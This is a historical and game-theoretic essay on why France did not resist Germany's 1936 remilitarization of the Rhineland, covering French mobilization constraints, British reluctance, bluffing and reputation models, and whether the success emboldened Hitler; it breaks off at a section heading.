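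Gamelin later denied that he had demanded general mobilization before any action. In his memoirs he blamed a misunderstanding by civilians who did not know the stages of mobilization. But Admiral Abrial, a professional officer, wrote the report of the 8 March meeting that records the demand. Gamelin's denial is partly true, since he did tell ministers on 7 March that the couverture was possible, and he later described limited operations that it could carry out. He still wanted general mobilization for any attempt to recover the whole Rhineland. Parker finds a similar discrepancy between Gamelin's memoirs and another witness's account. Gamelin recalled telling his senior generals that week to be ready to take up their commands, while General Tony Albord, who was present, remembered a gloomy speech about how little the army could do.

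At another cabinet meeting on the morning of 10 March, the minister for League affairs, Joseph Paul-Boncour, suggested calling up some reservists as a threat. Mussolini had done something similar in 1934, when he moved troops to the Brenner Pass to keep Hitler out of Austria. Maurin objected that Hitler had not yet entered Austria in 1934, but was already in the Rhineland and, as a dictator, could hardly back down. If the threat failed, France would have to send the men home within weeks, if only so that they could vote. Maurin asked whether the ministers were prepared to go to war. By his account, only Camille Chautemps, the minister of public works, replied, saying that nobody there wanted a war. Maurin was in his late seventies and blind when he testified, and Giro does not believe everything he said about the meeting, but his objection to an empty threat was sensible.

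Sarraut made a last attempt to persuade the generals to act at a meeting in his home, on the evening of 9 March by his account and 10 March by Gamelin's. He wanted a "police operation", a quick advance by a small force that would push the Germans back without starting a war. When he pointed out that France faced a symbolic force of thirty battalions at most, the generals answered that they were not sure of that, and that nobody could guarantee the fighting would stay local. The meeting ended without a decision.

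### Why the army had no small option

The generals' answer was partly an excuse, but France did have almost no forces that could cross a border at short notice. It had built its army to absorb millions of reservists and defend a fortified line.

In peacetime the army had about 400,000 men in France. Their main job was to train conscripts and provide the core of a wartime army of three million. According to Giro, 85 per cent of the wartime army's officers would have been reservists. Sending the peacetime units into Germany would have removed the core the reservists were supposed to form around. Parker accepts that this would have made a later general mobilization harder, but he doubts that it would have mattered.

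Mobilization went in stages:

- A simple alert moved men already in uniform to the frontier. This is what produced the 54,600 soldiers of 8 March.
- The war minister could then recall men who had recently finished their service. He did not need parliament's permission, but he had to report to it at once if it was sitting, or within eight days if it was not.
- The couverture was the last stage before general mobilization. Gamelin expected it to take eight days and bring the force to about 1.2 million men. Watt puts it at about 750,000.
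- General mobilization would have called up the whole army of three million.

Gamelin thought the couverture would be enough to seize the west bank of the river Saar between Saarbrücken and Merzig, or to occupy Luxembourg before the Germans did. Neither operation would have removed the German garrisons from Cologne, Koblenz or Mainz. Invading the Saar would also have been hard to justify publicly, because its inhabitants had voted overwhelmingly to rejoin Germany 14 months earlier. Gamelin said anything larger would need several armies and therefore general mobilization.

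An older plan for a faster operation, Plan D of October 1932, would have sent three infantry divisions, a cavalry division and a Senegalese brigade into the Saar, followed within six days by an army of 500,000 to occupy the rest of the zone. Gamelin said that it would now take three times as many men, because the German army had grown. General de Vaulgrenant had drawn up a more recent plan, but nobody told Sarraut about it at the meeting in his home. When he asked Maurin about it later, Maurin said vaguely that there had been several like it. Sarraut told the inquiry twelve years later that he would have ordered the army to carry out the plan if he had known. That is easy to say in hindsight, but it does show how little the generals did to find him an alternative.

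France had a mobile force for emergencies, but Gamelin ruled it out because it was not equipped to fight abroad and because most of its soldiers came from the colonies, which he thought would help German propaganda. According to Albord, someone at Gamelin's meeting with his senior generals suggested sending the divisions at Strasbourg, Nancy and Metz straight across the border, and calling up more men only if the Germans resisted. The objection was that these divisions were short of men and equipment and had no supply system for an advance. Albord blamed a clumsy military organization, which left France with only a hammer to hit a fly. General Hering, the military governor of Strasbourg, blamed the lack of a standing force of about 100,000 men who could march at the first signal.

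Equipment was poor too. General Dufieux told the inquiry that many tanks had unusable tracks or were missing machine guns, and that not one was completely ready. Gamelin blamed a shortage of money, but the historian Norman Gibbs found that, because of bad planning, the army left 59 per cent of its available funds unspent in 1933, 30 per cent in 1934 and 60 per cent in 1935. So the generals were right that their army was not ready for the task, but they were partly responsible for its condition.

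### The election, the franc and public opinion

Even if the army had been ready, Sarraut's government was badly placed to use it. It was a caretaker cabinet formed in January to govern until the elections of 26 April and 3 May, and France had gone through 11 cabinets in four years. General mobilization would have taken millions of voters away from their homes just before polling day. Sarraut also thought mobilization would turn a legitimate police operation into something like a declaration of war, for which all of Europe would blame France.

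Almost nobody outside the government was calling for action. Flandin wrote in his memoirs that he received no encouragement from the right or the left. He was defending himself, but Giro studied the French press of that month and found that his claim was accurate. Newspapers from the far-right *Action Française* to the communist *Humanité* opposed military intervention. *Le Jour*, on the right, warned against starting a war "to please Moscow". The socialist *Populaire* argued that it had been absurd to expect a country of 60 million people to leave part of its territory demilitarized 17 years after the war, and called for taking Hitler at his word on peace. The dead of the last war were a large part of the reason for this opposition, but so was domestic politics. The right blamed the government's pact with the Soviet Union for provoking Hitler, the left blamed the government's weakness over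 Ethiopia, and neither side wanted to help it fight.

Money was the other domestic problem. The couverture would have cost about 30 million francs a day, or close to a billion a month. Schuker (1986), in *France and the Remilitarization of the Rhineland, 1936*, argues that the state's finances were so weak that any further burden would very probably have set off a financial crisis. France did devalue the franc that September. But the ministers apparently never discussed what an operation would cost, and no finance ministry plan for one has come to light. Fear for the franc therefore probably did not decide the matter in March, though it would have become a serious obstacle if the cabinet had started preparing to march.

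### Britain and the "flagrant" breach

Within hours of the German move on 7 March, the British ambassador asked Flandin "very urgently" not to act alone, and above all not to take military action without first consulting London. Britain was a guarantor of Locarno, but its cabinet had already told an earlier foreign secretary, John Simon, that keeping the zone demilitarized "was not a vital British interest".

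Huang (1973), in *The British Perception of the Remilitarization of the Rhineland, 1936*, argues that the belief that the Rhineland was simply German territory came to override all others in London. British leaders settled on a policy only on 9 March, and by then, in Huang's view, they were dismissing any information that did not fit this belief. The politician Lord Lothian told Flandin that the Germans were "only going into their own back garden". Most people in Britain did not see the march as aggression, which was not the same as pacifism. In a huge unofficial ballot in 1935, 74 per cent of those who answered the question supported military measures against an aggressor.

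Britain and France also distrusted each other. In December 1935 the British foreign secretary, Samuel Hoare, and the French premier, Pierre Laval, had tentatively agreed on a plan to end the Ethiopian war largely on Italy's terms. The plan leaked from France, the British public was outraged, and Hoare had to resign. The affair made his successor, Anthony Eden, even more suspicious of the French. The British fleet was in the Mediterranean because of the same war. Durand-Viel told the other French chiefs on 8 March that the fleet would need two weeks after the end of the Ethiopian affair to reach the Channel or the North Sea.

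When the Locarno powers met in Paris on 10 March, Flandin demanded what amounted to an ultimatum to Germany. Watt thinks he suggested that France would intervene alone if it had to. He was probably bluffing, since he had promised the British ambassador three days earlier that France would not act alone. Eden had no authority to agree and got the talks moved to London. By Flandin's account, Prime Minister Stanley Baldwin told him there that Britain was in no state to fight and could not accept any policy that risked war. Britain later offered staff talks as compensation, but in them it could promise only two divisions within 15 days of the outbreak of war.

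The dispute over whether the breach was "flagrant" enough to justify immediate action gave both governments a respectable reason to wait. Sarraut thought the Locarno treaty allowed France to act at once in self-defence, but his foreign ministry insisted that France would need the backing of the League or the guarantors even for a march into the Saar, to avoid looking like the aggressor. A senior Belgian official, van Langenhove, had predicted this on 1 February. He wrote that using force over the demilitarized zone would look like a preventive war, and asked which country's public would support one.

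Flandin, the foreign minister, had expressed a similar view before the crisis. On 27 February he told the Belgian ambassador that France would not order general mobilization over the zone, because that would be an aggressive act. He had therefore already ruled out general mobilization when the generals asked for it on 8 March.

Watt doubts that the need for League approval held France back. He thinks the League was useful to the cabinet mainly because it let the divided ministers put off a decision. The French historian Pierre Renouvin similarly believed that French leaders were rather glad to have British opposition as an excuse. Both are probably right about the motives of some ministers, but Britain's refusal was real. If France had gone in alone, it would have risked a breach with the only strong ally it could expect in a long war.

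### Would the true numbers have changed the decision?

Schuker and Parker disagree about how free France was to act. Schuker believes that France could hardly have done anything else in March 1936, and that the chance to stop Hitler without risking a major war had already passed. Parker thinks a large attack by the couverture would "have promised success", because many German soldiers were poorly trained and Germany had no trained reserves behind them. He also thinks the political decision was closer than it looks. Sarraut perhaps could not have carried the cabinet alone, but he probably could have if Flandin had been bolder. Parker cites Jean Zay, a junior minister, who wrote that "M. Flandin proposed nothing" on this occasion, though Zay had never seen a cabinet overrule a minister who had made up his mind on a matter in his own field.

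Parker's argument depends more on a different foreign minister than on better intelligence. Correct numbers would have made it harder for the generals to dismiss Sarraut's thirty battalions. Maurin told the inquiry that France's peacetime forces were less than half the size of the German army, police and paramilitaries together, and he could not have made that comparison without the inflated count. But the generals mainly feared that a small operation would grow into a war with the whole German army, and that fear had little to do with the number of men in the Rhineland. Even Plan D, which they had made for a much weaker Germany, called for 500,000 men, more than the whole peacetime army in France.

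Flandin also received fairly accurate assessments at the time. Dobler telegraphed him on 8 March that the German army was not yet equipped to settle the matter by fighting and that conditions favoured a French intervention. The next day the ambassador in Berlin reported that the Germans feared nothing more than a war. Neither message changed French policy. On this evidence, Schuker's argument about what this government would have done is the more convincing one, whatever a bolder government might have achieved.

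Some Frenchmen suspected a bluff but did not want to call it. On 9 March Mandel tried to persuade his friend François de Wendel, a steel magnate from Lorraine, that France should act now because delay would favor Germany. De Wendel answered that France could do whatever it liked with Britain, but not with only the Russians and the small eastern allies. It was annoying "to let oneself be bluffed", he said, but France was hardly ready, either morally or materially. Four days later Mandel himself told another politician that France could not mobilize so close to an election.

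## Why can a bluff by the weaker side succeed, and what does success teach?

A weaker side can bluff successfully because the defender cannot tell whether the bluffer will fight, and a wrong guess could mean war. De Wendel's answer to Mandel shows that a defender may suspect a bluff and still prefer not to test it. Success then gives the bluffer reason to think the defender is less willing to fight, which can make a previously foolish risk worth taking. That reasoning is sound, within limits, but it can fail badly if the next dispute matters more to the defender or if the defender has also learned from the first one.

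### Why neither side can simply ask

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states fight when war harms both sides and there should usually be a settlement that both prefer. Suppose two states can either divide $100 or fight a war that costs each of them $20 and gives the winner the whole $100. If their chances are even, each expects $30 from war, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. But if each is certain it will win, each expects $80 from war, and no split can give both that much.

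States could correct such mistakes by telling each other how strong they are and what they would fight for, but Fearon argues that they have an incentive to misrepresent this private information. A government that would give way can get better terms by claiming that it would fight. Its opponents know this, so they discount the claim even when it is true.

Fearon's model of a fait accompli shows how much a weaker state can gain. State A takes a share *x* of a disputed prize, and state B either accepts this or goes to war. A would win the war with probability *p*, and fighting would do B harm equal to a share *c* of the prize. B keeps 1 − *x* if it accepts and can expect 1 − *p* − *c* if it fights, so it accepts any *x* up to *p* + *c*. If A has only a 30 per cent chance of winning and the harm to B would equal a fifth of the prize, A can safely take half. This involves no bluff, because B's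 dislike of war adds to what A can take.

But A usually does not know *c*, and then it may do better by running a risk. Suppose that *c* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.4, that A's chance of winning is still 30 per cent, and that war would reduce A's payoff by 0.1. A can safely take 0.3, but it does best on average by taking 0.45, even though B will then fight 37.5 per cent of the time. A sticks to the safe amount only if war would reduce its payoff by at least 0.4.

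Letting B speak first does not help. Fearon proves that if B loses nothing by making an announcement, A will choose the same *x* whatever B says, provided A does not choose at random. If some statement made A take less, every B would make it, whether or not it was willing to fight, so A would learn nothing from it. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but the German foreign secretary had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

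Hitler's vow to succumb rather than capitulate and Sarraut's promise about Strasbourg were both statements that a government could easily make without intending to fight. A signal is more convincing if such a government would hesitate to send it. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad and staking the government's standing at home. These signals can bring war closer, because they make it harder to back down. Paul-Boncour's idea of calling up reservists would have been such a signal. Maurin objected that France would soon have to send them home, which amounted to saying that a government unwilling to fight could not sustain the call-up.

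### A bluffing game

In Fearon's model, the challenger is unsure about the defender. The French, as defenders, were also unsure whether Hitler would fight. A small game with made-up numbers shows the effect of this second uncertainty.

A challenger is either weak or strong, and only the challenger knows which. The defender thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it is weak. A strong challenger always moves. A weak one can stay at home for a payoff of 0, or bluff by moving and then retreat if the defender resists. The payoffs after a move are as follows.

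| | Defender resists | Defender yields |
|---|---|---|
| Weak challenger | Challenger −5, defender +3 | Challenger +5, defender 0 |
| Strong challenger | Defender −8 | Defender 0 |

If every weak challenger bluffed, the defender would do better to resist than to yield. Four challengers in five are weak, so resisting would bring the defender 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 8 = 0.8 on average. But if the defender always resisted, weak challengers would expect it and stay at home. Every challenger who moved would then be strong, the defender would do better to yield, and bluffing would become safe again.

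The game settles down only when each side is unpredictable enough to leave the other with no better choice. This is its equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on by changing its own. Call the probability that a weak challenger bluffs *b*. The defender has no reason to prefer either response when its expected gain from catching bluffers equals its expected loss from fighting strong challengers:

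0.8*b* × 3 = 0.2 × 8, so *b* = 2/3.

Call the probability that the defender resists *r*. A weak challenger has no reason to prefer bluffing or staying at home when

5(1 − *r*) = 5*r*, so *r* = 1/2.

Weak challengers therefore bluff two times in three, and half of their bluffs succeed. In 150 disputes, 120 challengers would be weak and 30 strong. All 30 strong challengers and 80 of the weak ones would move, so the defender would know that nearly three in four moves were bluffs. It still could not gain by resisting more often. If it resisted half of the moves, it would win 3 points against each of 40 bluffers and lose 8 points against each of 15 strong challengers, for a net gain of zero.

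Fairly small changes in what the defender believes can also end resistance. If the defender thought the chance of a strong challenger was 30 per cent instead of 20, resisting would lose 0.3 on average even if every weak challenger bluffed. The defender would then always yield, and every weak challenger would move. This happens once the defender's estimate passes 3/11, or about 27 per cent. When the estimate is just below that level, a challenger gains a great deal by looking slightly more dangerous.

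This applies whenever the challenger cannot predict whether someone like Mandel or someone like Flandin will win the cabinet's argument, even if nobody in the cabinet decides at random. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence*, recommends something similar for promises whose exact limits are unclear. A country that cannot respond to every small violation may benefit from a reputation for sometimes responding unreasonably, much as a few randomly placed booby traps can protect a border that has no reliable tripwire.

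The defender could deter all bluffing if it could bind itself in advance to resist slightly more than half of all moves. But then only strong challengers would move, and the defender would want to break its promise each time. This is why Schelling emphasizes giving up one's own options. An army that has burned the bridge behind it doesn't have to convince anyone that it would rather fight than retreat, because it can no longer retreat.

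### When retreat is cheap

Suppose that a weak challenger loses only 2.5 if it has to retreat. If the defender still resists half the time, a bluff now gains 1.25 on average. To make bluffing unattractive, the defender has to resist often enough that

5(1 − *r*) = 2.5*r*, so *r* = 2/3.

To deter a bluff, the defender must resist with a probability of at least the challenger's gain from success divided by the sum of that gain and its loss if resisted. With a gain of 5 and a loss of 1, the defender must resist at least five times in six. If the challenger can retreat without loss, even a defender that resists 99 times in 100 cannot deter the attempt.

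When weak challengers lose less by retreating, they still bluff two times in three in equilibrium, because that rate depends only on the defender's payoffs. But the defender has to resist more often, so it also fights strong challengers more often.

Challengers therefore try to make retreat easy. Schelling describes how a state can stop a convoy or fly over a border and, if it meets resistance, say the act was accidental or unauthorized. If nobody objects, it carries on and treats the incident as a precedent. Schelling compares this to a driver who rolls up to a car blocking the road and nudges its bumper instead of speeding at it. He risks only a little paint, and he can keep pushing if the other driver gives way.

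The march into the Rhineland was a poor example of this. Hitler announced it to the Reichstag with foreign journalists watching, so he could hardly have called it a misunderstanding. A secret order to leave without fighting would have saved soldiers' lives but not his prestige. The actual orders provided for a battle near the border and a retreat to the Rhine, which would have made failure even more damaging. Hitler was probably much closer to the version of the game where a failed bluff does serious harm than the popular story implies. A fairly modest chance of French resistance should have deterred him, but he went ahead because he thought the chance was small.

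This reasoning does not apply when retreat would hurt a leader more than a lost battle would, because even a weak challenger will then fight. Maurin suspected that Hitler was in this position, because a dictator could hardly back down.

### When the defender knows the truth

Now suppose the defender values the zone at 3, and expelling even a weak challenger would bring losses of 4 in money, casualties and damaged alliances. Resisting a weak challenger now brings −1 instead of +3, and resisting a strong one is worse still. The defender therefore always yields, even if it can read the challenger's secret orders.

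In this version every challenger moves, and none needs to deceive anyone. Better intelligence would not help the defender, because nothing it could learn would change its decision. This version fits Sarraut's cabinet better than the first does, since accurate reports from Cologne and Berlin made no difference.

A defender in this position might still have prevented the move by threatening beforehand to respond. Schelling separates deterrence, which aims to stop an opponent from starting something, from what he calls *compellence*, which aims to make an opponent do something, such as leave. To deter, a state can prepare its response and wait, leaving the opponent to decide whether to risk a clash. To compel, it usually has to act first, set a deadline and make clear how far the other side must go. "Stop where you are" is a simpler demand than "go back", and it is less humiliating to obey because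 nobody can prove that the opponent was going to advance.

A fait accompli forces the defender to switch from deterrence to compellence. Maurin made essentially this distinction when he contrasted the Brenner in 1934, where Hitler had only to stay out, with the Rhineland, where he would have had to leave. The defender can still succeed after the switch. In 1962 the United States failed to deter the Soviet Union from putting missiles in Cuba, but then imposed a naval blockade that it could hold in place while Soviet captains decided whether to sail into it. But Schelling notes that the blockade alone could not get the missiles removed.

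A challenger can also exploit the losses a defender would suffer by fighting if it takes a little at a time. Suppose a territory is worth 10 to its defender, and driving an intruder out of any part of it would mean losses of 4. The defender will fight for the whole territory but not for a quarter of it, worth 2.5, so if it judges each quarter separately it will lose all four. Schelling illustrates these "salami tactics" with a child who has been told not to go in the water. He puts his feet in, then stands up, then wades without going deeper, until his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

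*Salami Tactics* (2021) models a state's decision to use this method and finds five conditions that make it attractive: retaliation would be costly for the state, the defender is unlikely to reverse the gain, the fait accompli is easy to carry out, the state can calm fears that it will take more, and there is more to take. Hitler's peace offers of 7 March directly addressed the fear that he would take more.

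The defender can avoid losing ground step by step by treating the first step as part of the whole. Schelling argues that a country's commitments depend on each other. If the United States let the Soviet Union take California, he writes, it could not expect the Soviets to believe that it would fight for Texas. How much a defender loses by giving way therefore depends on what the challenger learns from it.

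### What an unopposed move teaches

The challenger would learn nothing from a success in the bluffing game, because it knew from the start that the defender would resist half the time. It can learn only if it is unsure what kind of defender it faces. This kind of learning seems common in real crises. Fearon writes that leaders very often revise their view of an opponent's willingness to fight, although he knows of no clear case in which they took an opponent's tough stance as evidence of greater military strength.

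Suppose that a firm defender resists 80 per cent of challenges and a soft one resists 10 per cent, and that the challenger thinks each kind equally likely. It then expects resistance with a probability of 45 per cent. Imagine 200 such defenders, half of them firm. When challenged, 20 of the firm ones and 90 of the soft ones yield. So if a defender yields, the chance that it is firm is 20 in 110, or about 18 per cent. The probability that it will resist next time is

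0.18 × 80% + 0.82 × 10% ≈ 23%.

If the defender resists, the estimate rises instead. Eighty firm defenders and ten soft ones resist, so the chance that this one is firm is 80 in 90, or 89 per cent. That puts the expected probability of resistance next time at about 72 per cent.

The challenger now gets a second, more dangerous opportunity, which gains 5 if nobody resists and loses 10 if somebody does. It is worth taking only if the probability of resistance is below one in three. Before the first move, when that probability was 45 per cent, the gamble would have lost 1.75 on average. After an unopposed first move it gains about 1.6 on average, and after a resisted one it would lose about 5.8. The first success is therefore enough to make the second gamble worth taking, even if the challenger is not overconfident.

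Further successes have less and less effect on the estimate but still widen the range of risks worth taking.

| Unopposed moves so far | Chance that the defender is firm | Expected resistance | Largest loss worth risking for a gain of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% | 6 |
| 1 | 18% | 23% | 17 |
| 2 | 5% | 13% | 33 |
| 3 | 1% | 11% | 41 |

The first move can also be worth making just for what the challenger learns from it. There is a 55 per cent chance that it will go unopposed and open up a second gamble worth about 1.6, which adds nearly 0.9 to its value. A challenger that looks ahead will therefore accept a small expected loss on the first move. In the bluffing game, the defender can find out whether the challenger is weak only by resisting. France never found out what Hitler would have done if it had resisted.

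An unopposed move may change the balance of military power as well as beliefs. Fearon points out that territory can be a source of military power, so a state that gives some up is less able to refuse the next demand. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted to defend Leningrad, partly because the Finns did not trust him to stop there. The Rhineland was strategic territory of this kind, and German soldiers there made any later French advance harder, whatever Hitler had concluded about French resolve.

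### Resisting for the sake of reputation

If yielding encourages the next challenge, a defender may have reason to fight for something that would not otherwise be worth fighting for. In the version where the defender loses 1 by expelling a weak opponent, resisting becomes worthwhile if it also prevents a later loss of 4. Schelling adds that even hopeless resistance can serve this purpose, because heavy losses in one conquest may discourage the attacker from trying another.

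Economists took some time to show that this could be rational. In a puzzle by Reinhard Selten, a chain store has a monopoly in several towns and faces a possible rival in each of them, one after another. The store can start a price war, which hurts both, or accept the rival. A perfectly rational store never fights, and every rival enters, even though common sense suggests fighting the first few to scare off the rest. The store has no reason to fight the last rival, since nobody is left to scare. The rivals know this, so fighting the second-last one is pointless too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier rival, back to the first.

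In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) found that this result no longer holds if rivals see a small chance that the store is "strong", meaning that it prefers to fight. A weak store then has a reason to imitate a strong one, because once it gives way, everyone will know it is weak.

In one of their examples, rivals put the chance of a strong store at 10 per cent, and a rival gains from entering only if a price war is less than 50 per cent likely. A weak store would fight any rival while more than four remain. With four left, it would still fight nearly four times in five, so none of these rivals enters. With three left, imitating a strong store is worth less, and the next rival enters. A weak store fights that rival one time in three. If the store fights, the two remaining rivals raise their estimate that it is strong from 10 to 25 per cent. If it gives way, the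 estimate drops to zero and both enter. With a long enough series of rivals, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a strong store keeps the early ones out.

This works only if the store values later rounds enough relative to the present one. Kreps and Wilson show that otherwise a weak store gives way at the first challenge. The French caretaker cabinet, seven weeks from an election, was in much the same position, since it would have borne the burden of building a reputation that benefited its successors.

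Kreps and Wilson acknowledge that their results depend heavily on their assumptions. In their model a single retreat destroys a reputation, whereas in the example of firm and soft defenders it leaves an 18 per cent chance that the defender is firm. They also suspect that a theorist could get almost any result by choosing the right initial uncertainty. Their model therefore shows that fighting for reputation can make sense, but we cannot use it to work out how much reputation France lost in March 1936.

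### When the lesson is wrong

The 23 per cent figure assumes that a firm defender is firm about everything, but a government may yield over something it cares little about and still fight over something else. If the first dispute has no bearing on the second, the probability of resistance is still 45 per cent. A challenger who is unsure whether the first result applies to the second dispute can expect to gain from another gamble only if the chance that it applies is at least 52 per cent. Many people in Britain thought of the Rhineland as Germany's own back garden, so British inaction there was weak evidence of what Britain would do if Germany attacked another country.

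A defender may also yield in one place so that it can stand firm in another. Treisman (2004), in *Rational Appeasement*, answers Kreps and Wilson with models of a state that has limited resources and faces several challengers. Conceding to one may be the only way to keep enough strength to deter the others. A challenger who took such a concession as a sign that the defender would yield everywhere would be mistaken, and might next press a claim that the defender had saved its forces to resist.

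Levine and Ohanian, in *When to Appease and When to Punish*, model a small attack that a larger one may follow. In some equilibria, different kinds of defender respond differently, so the response reveals which kind the attacker faces. In a pooling equilibrium, all defenders respond alike, and the usual view that appeasement signals weakness and invites further attacks is wrong. An attacker who does not know which equilibrium it is in cannot tell how much appeasement reveals about the defender.

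The defender also learns from the first move. It has seen that the challenger breaks agreements, and it may rearm, look for allies or replace the ministers who gave way. Suppose this makes a soft defender resist 30 per cent of the time instead of 10. After one unopposed move, the challenger should then expect resistance with a probability of 39 per cent, and the second gamble again loses on average. An increase to just 23 per cent would cancel the advantage. A challenger can easily miss a change of this size, because it has only seen how the defender responded before the change. Fearon mentions a common explanation of the war in 1939, that Hitler misjudged how willing Britain and France had become to resist his drive to the east.

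## Did the success of 1936 make Hitler bolder?

The success of 1936 probably did make Hitler bolder. It made western Germany easier to defend, weakened France's alliances and embarrassed the advisers who had urged caution. These effects probably emboldened him more than any belief that France and Britain would always give way. When he explained to his commanders in 1937 why the Western powers would probably not stop him, he cited their current problems and interests, not their failure to act over the Rhineland. By August 1939 he was also citing their past weakness, but his example was the Munich conference of 1938.

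### Warnings in March 1936

Several people predicted at the time that an unopposed march would lead to further moves by Hitler. The best-known warning is the one Mandel gave the French cabinet on 8 March, which Giro quotes from Lazareff's account. Mandel said that if France let the provocation pass, Hitler would feel that "he can try anything with impunity", and added, "And he will try everything." He also warned that France would be giving up its right to intervene later and could no longer help its eastern allies.

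Lazareff published this in 1942, so hindsight may have shaped the exact words. But his sources were ministers who had no obvious reason to invent a warning they had failed to heed. Déat, who argued against Mandel that day, also remembered Mandel taking a hard line. In Déat's version, Mandel wanted a large mobilization to impress Germany but did not want to fight on German soil.

Consul Dobler's telegram from Cologne is better evidence because he sent it on 8 March. He reported that the economic crisis had already damaged Hitler's standing, and that Hitler would become more popular if the Rhineland move succeeded and unpopular if it failed. He warned that unless France reacted at once, unanimously and very firmly, it would lose all credit with Germans, who would regard it as unworthy of a duel.

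Others made similar predictions over the following week. Bertrand de Jouvenel, a French journalist who had interviewed Hitler in February, told a Paris audience on 14 March that the Germans were learning from French policy that they could get nothing from France by negotiating and everything by force. Two days later Pope Pius XI told the French ambassador that Hitler would go on to Danzig, Memel, the Polish Corridor and the Sudetenland, but would take Austria first. Hitler did take Austria first, and by September 1939 he had seized or attacked every other place on the Pope's list.

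These forecasts were impressive, but they do not prove that French inaction caused what followed. The Pope could name the targets because German nationalists had wanted them for years. Hitler might have pursued them whatever France did in March 1936, so we need evidence of how the success affected his decisions.

### Earlier successes

Hitler had broken limits without punishment before the Rhineland. He left the League of Nations and the disarmament conference in October 1933, and in March 1935 he announced conscription, which the Treaty of Versailles forbade. Three months later, Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a larger navy, including submarines. Winston Churchill, then a Conservative MP with no government post, told the House of Commons in March 1936 that Hitler kept bringing home trophies, and that even Germans who disliked the regime would find it hard to oppose a government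 that did so.

Ordinary Germans had noticed too. Victor Klemperer, a Jewish scholar in Dresden, wrote in his diary on 8 March that three months earlier he would have expected war that same evening. Now his butcher said, "They won't risk anything," and Klemperer and everyone around him expected nothing to happen.

If Hitler had already learned as much as the butcher, the Rhineland may have taught him little. In the earlier example of firm and soft defenders, a third unopposed move lowers the expected chance of resistance only from 13 to 11 per cent. But that calculation treats every move as an equally good test. The Rhineland was a much harder test of France than Germany's departure from the League, so French inaction over it was more informative. Leaving the League took nothing directly from France, while the march removed a protection on France's own border when the French army was still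 the stronger one.

Hitler's temperament is another explanation for his boldness, but it cannot by itself explain why he took larger risks in 1938 and 1939 than in 1934. He was willing to gamble before the Rhineland. The historian Niall Ferguson quotes his admission that "All my life I have played va banque", a gambler's term for staking everything on one bet. But he also responded to danger. He backed away from Austria in 1934 when Mussolini moved troops to the Brenner, and he nearly called off the Rhineland march two days before it began.

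### From the Rhineland to the conference of 1937

Goebbels's diary shows the mood in Berlin once the danger seemed to have passed. In one entry he concluded that France would not act, Britain was passive, Italy was disappointed and America was uninterested. "The world belongs to the brave," he wrote. The historian Max Braubach, whom Giro cites, thinks Hitler concluded that the Western powers would fight only if he attacked their own territory. Neville Chamberlain, then Britain's finance minister, made a similar point in a speech that June, arguing that nations could not be relied on to go to extremes "unless their vital interests are threatened".

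If Hitler drew that conclusion, he was slow to act on it. Germany intervened in the Spanish Civil War from the summer of 1936 but seized no territory for two years. According to Watt, Foreign Minister Neurath told the American diplomat William Bullitt that Germany would do nothing active abroad "until the Rhineland had been digested". That would change, Neurath said, once Germany had built fortifications there and the countries of central Europe realized that France could no longer enter German territory at will. Neurath was cautious and may have been describing his own preferences. But a government that was sure France would never march would have had less reason to wait for fortifications.

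The most detailed evidence of Hitler's own reasoning comes from a secret conference on 5 November 1937. Hossbach (1937), in *Summary of Hitler’s Meeting with the Heads of the Armed Services*, wrote up the discussion five days later. Hitler told Blomberg, Neurath and the heads of the army, navy and air force that Germany needed more land in Europe and could get it only by force. He asked them to treat what he said as his last will if he died. Then he described three situations in which Germany should act:

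- by 1943–45 at the latest, because after that other countries' rearmament would erode Germany's advantage;
- earlier, if a domestic crisis in France tied down the French army;
- earlier, perhaps even in 1938, if France became caught up in a war with another country, most likely Italy.

The first targets would be Czechoslovakia and Austria. Hitler believed that Britain almost certainly, and France probably, had already "tacitly written off the Czechs". Britain had troubles in its empire and did not want another long European war. France was unlikely to attack without Britain, especially since German fortifications in the west might stop a French advance.

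These are arguments about current strength and interests. Hitler's historical examples of successful risk-taking were the wars of Frederick the Great and Bismarck. He mentioned Ethiopia mostly to show that the British Empire was losing prestige. He never argued that France would stay out because it had stayed out in 1936. The closest he came was an opening remark that his views drew on his four and a half years in power.

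Hitler's audience may have affected what he said. Wright and Stafford, in *A Blueprint for World War?*, explain that the commanders had wanted the meeting because a steel shortage was holding up rearmament. Hitler therefore had good reason to talk to them about armaments and timing. He might have said more to Goebbels about French weakness of will.

Blomberg and Fritsch insisted several times that Germany must not have Britain and France as enemies, and argued that even a France at war with Italy could put a stronger army on Germany's western border. Although both men had seen France fail to act against a much weaker Germany twenty months earlier, they still judged the danger by the forces France could send.

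### A stronger position in the west

Hitler's point about fortifications shows how remilitarizing the Rhineland could have made him bolder even if he learned nothing from it about French resolve. Once its troops were in the zone, Germany could build the Westwall, a line of defences along its western border, though most of it was built from 1938 on. By the autumn of 1938, a French army trying to help the Czechs would have had to get past German garrisons and partly built fortifications.

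France also lost the easiest way around them. On 14 October 1936 Belgium announced that it would follow an independent foreign policy, and in April 1937 Britain and France released it from its Locarno obligations. The former French prime minister André Tardieu summed up what this meant if France had to fight Germany: "no base; no overflight; no passage". Belgium had asked to end formal contacts between the French and Belgian general staffs even before the march, so the march was not the only cause of its change in policy.

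France's eastern alliances suffered too. After the 1936 elections, Léon Blum's new French government proposed a mutual assistance treaty with Czechoslovakia, Romania and Yugoslavia, which were allied as the Little Entente. According to Giro, the three countries turned it down because the events of March had shaken their confidence in France. Meanwhile, Germany used trade to draw Romania and Yugoslavia away from the French alliance system.

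But much of Germany's growing strength did not come from the Rhineland. Giro cites estimates by the historian Paul Kennedy that Germany spent about twice as much as France on arms in 1935, and three to seven times as much in the following years. Even if France had kept the zone demilitarized, Hitler would have had a far larger army in 1938 than in 1936. Holding the Rhineland made that army more useful, because fewer soldiers could guard the west while the rest attacked elsewhere.

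### Hitler and his advisers

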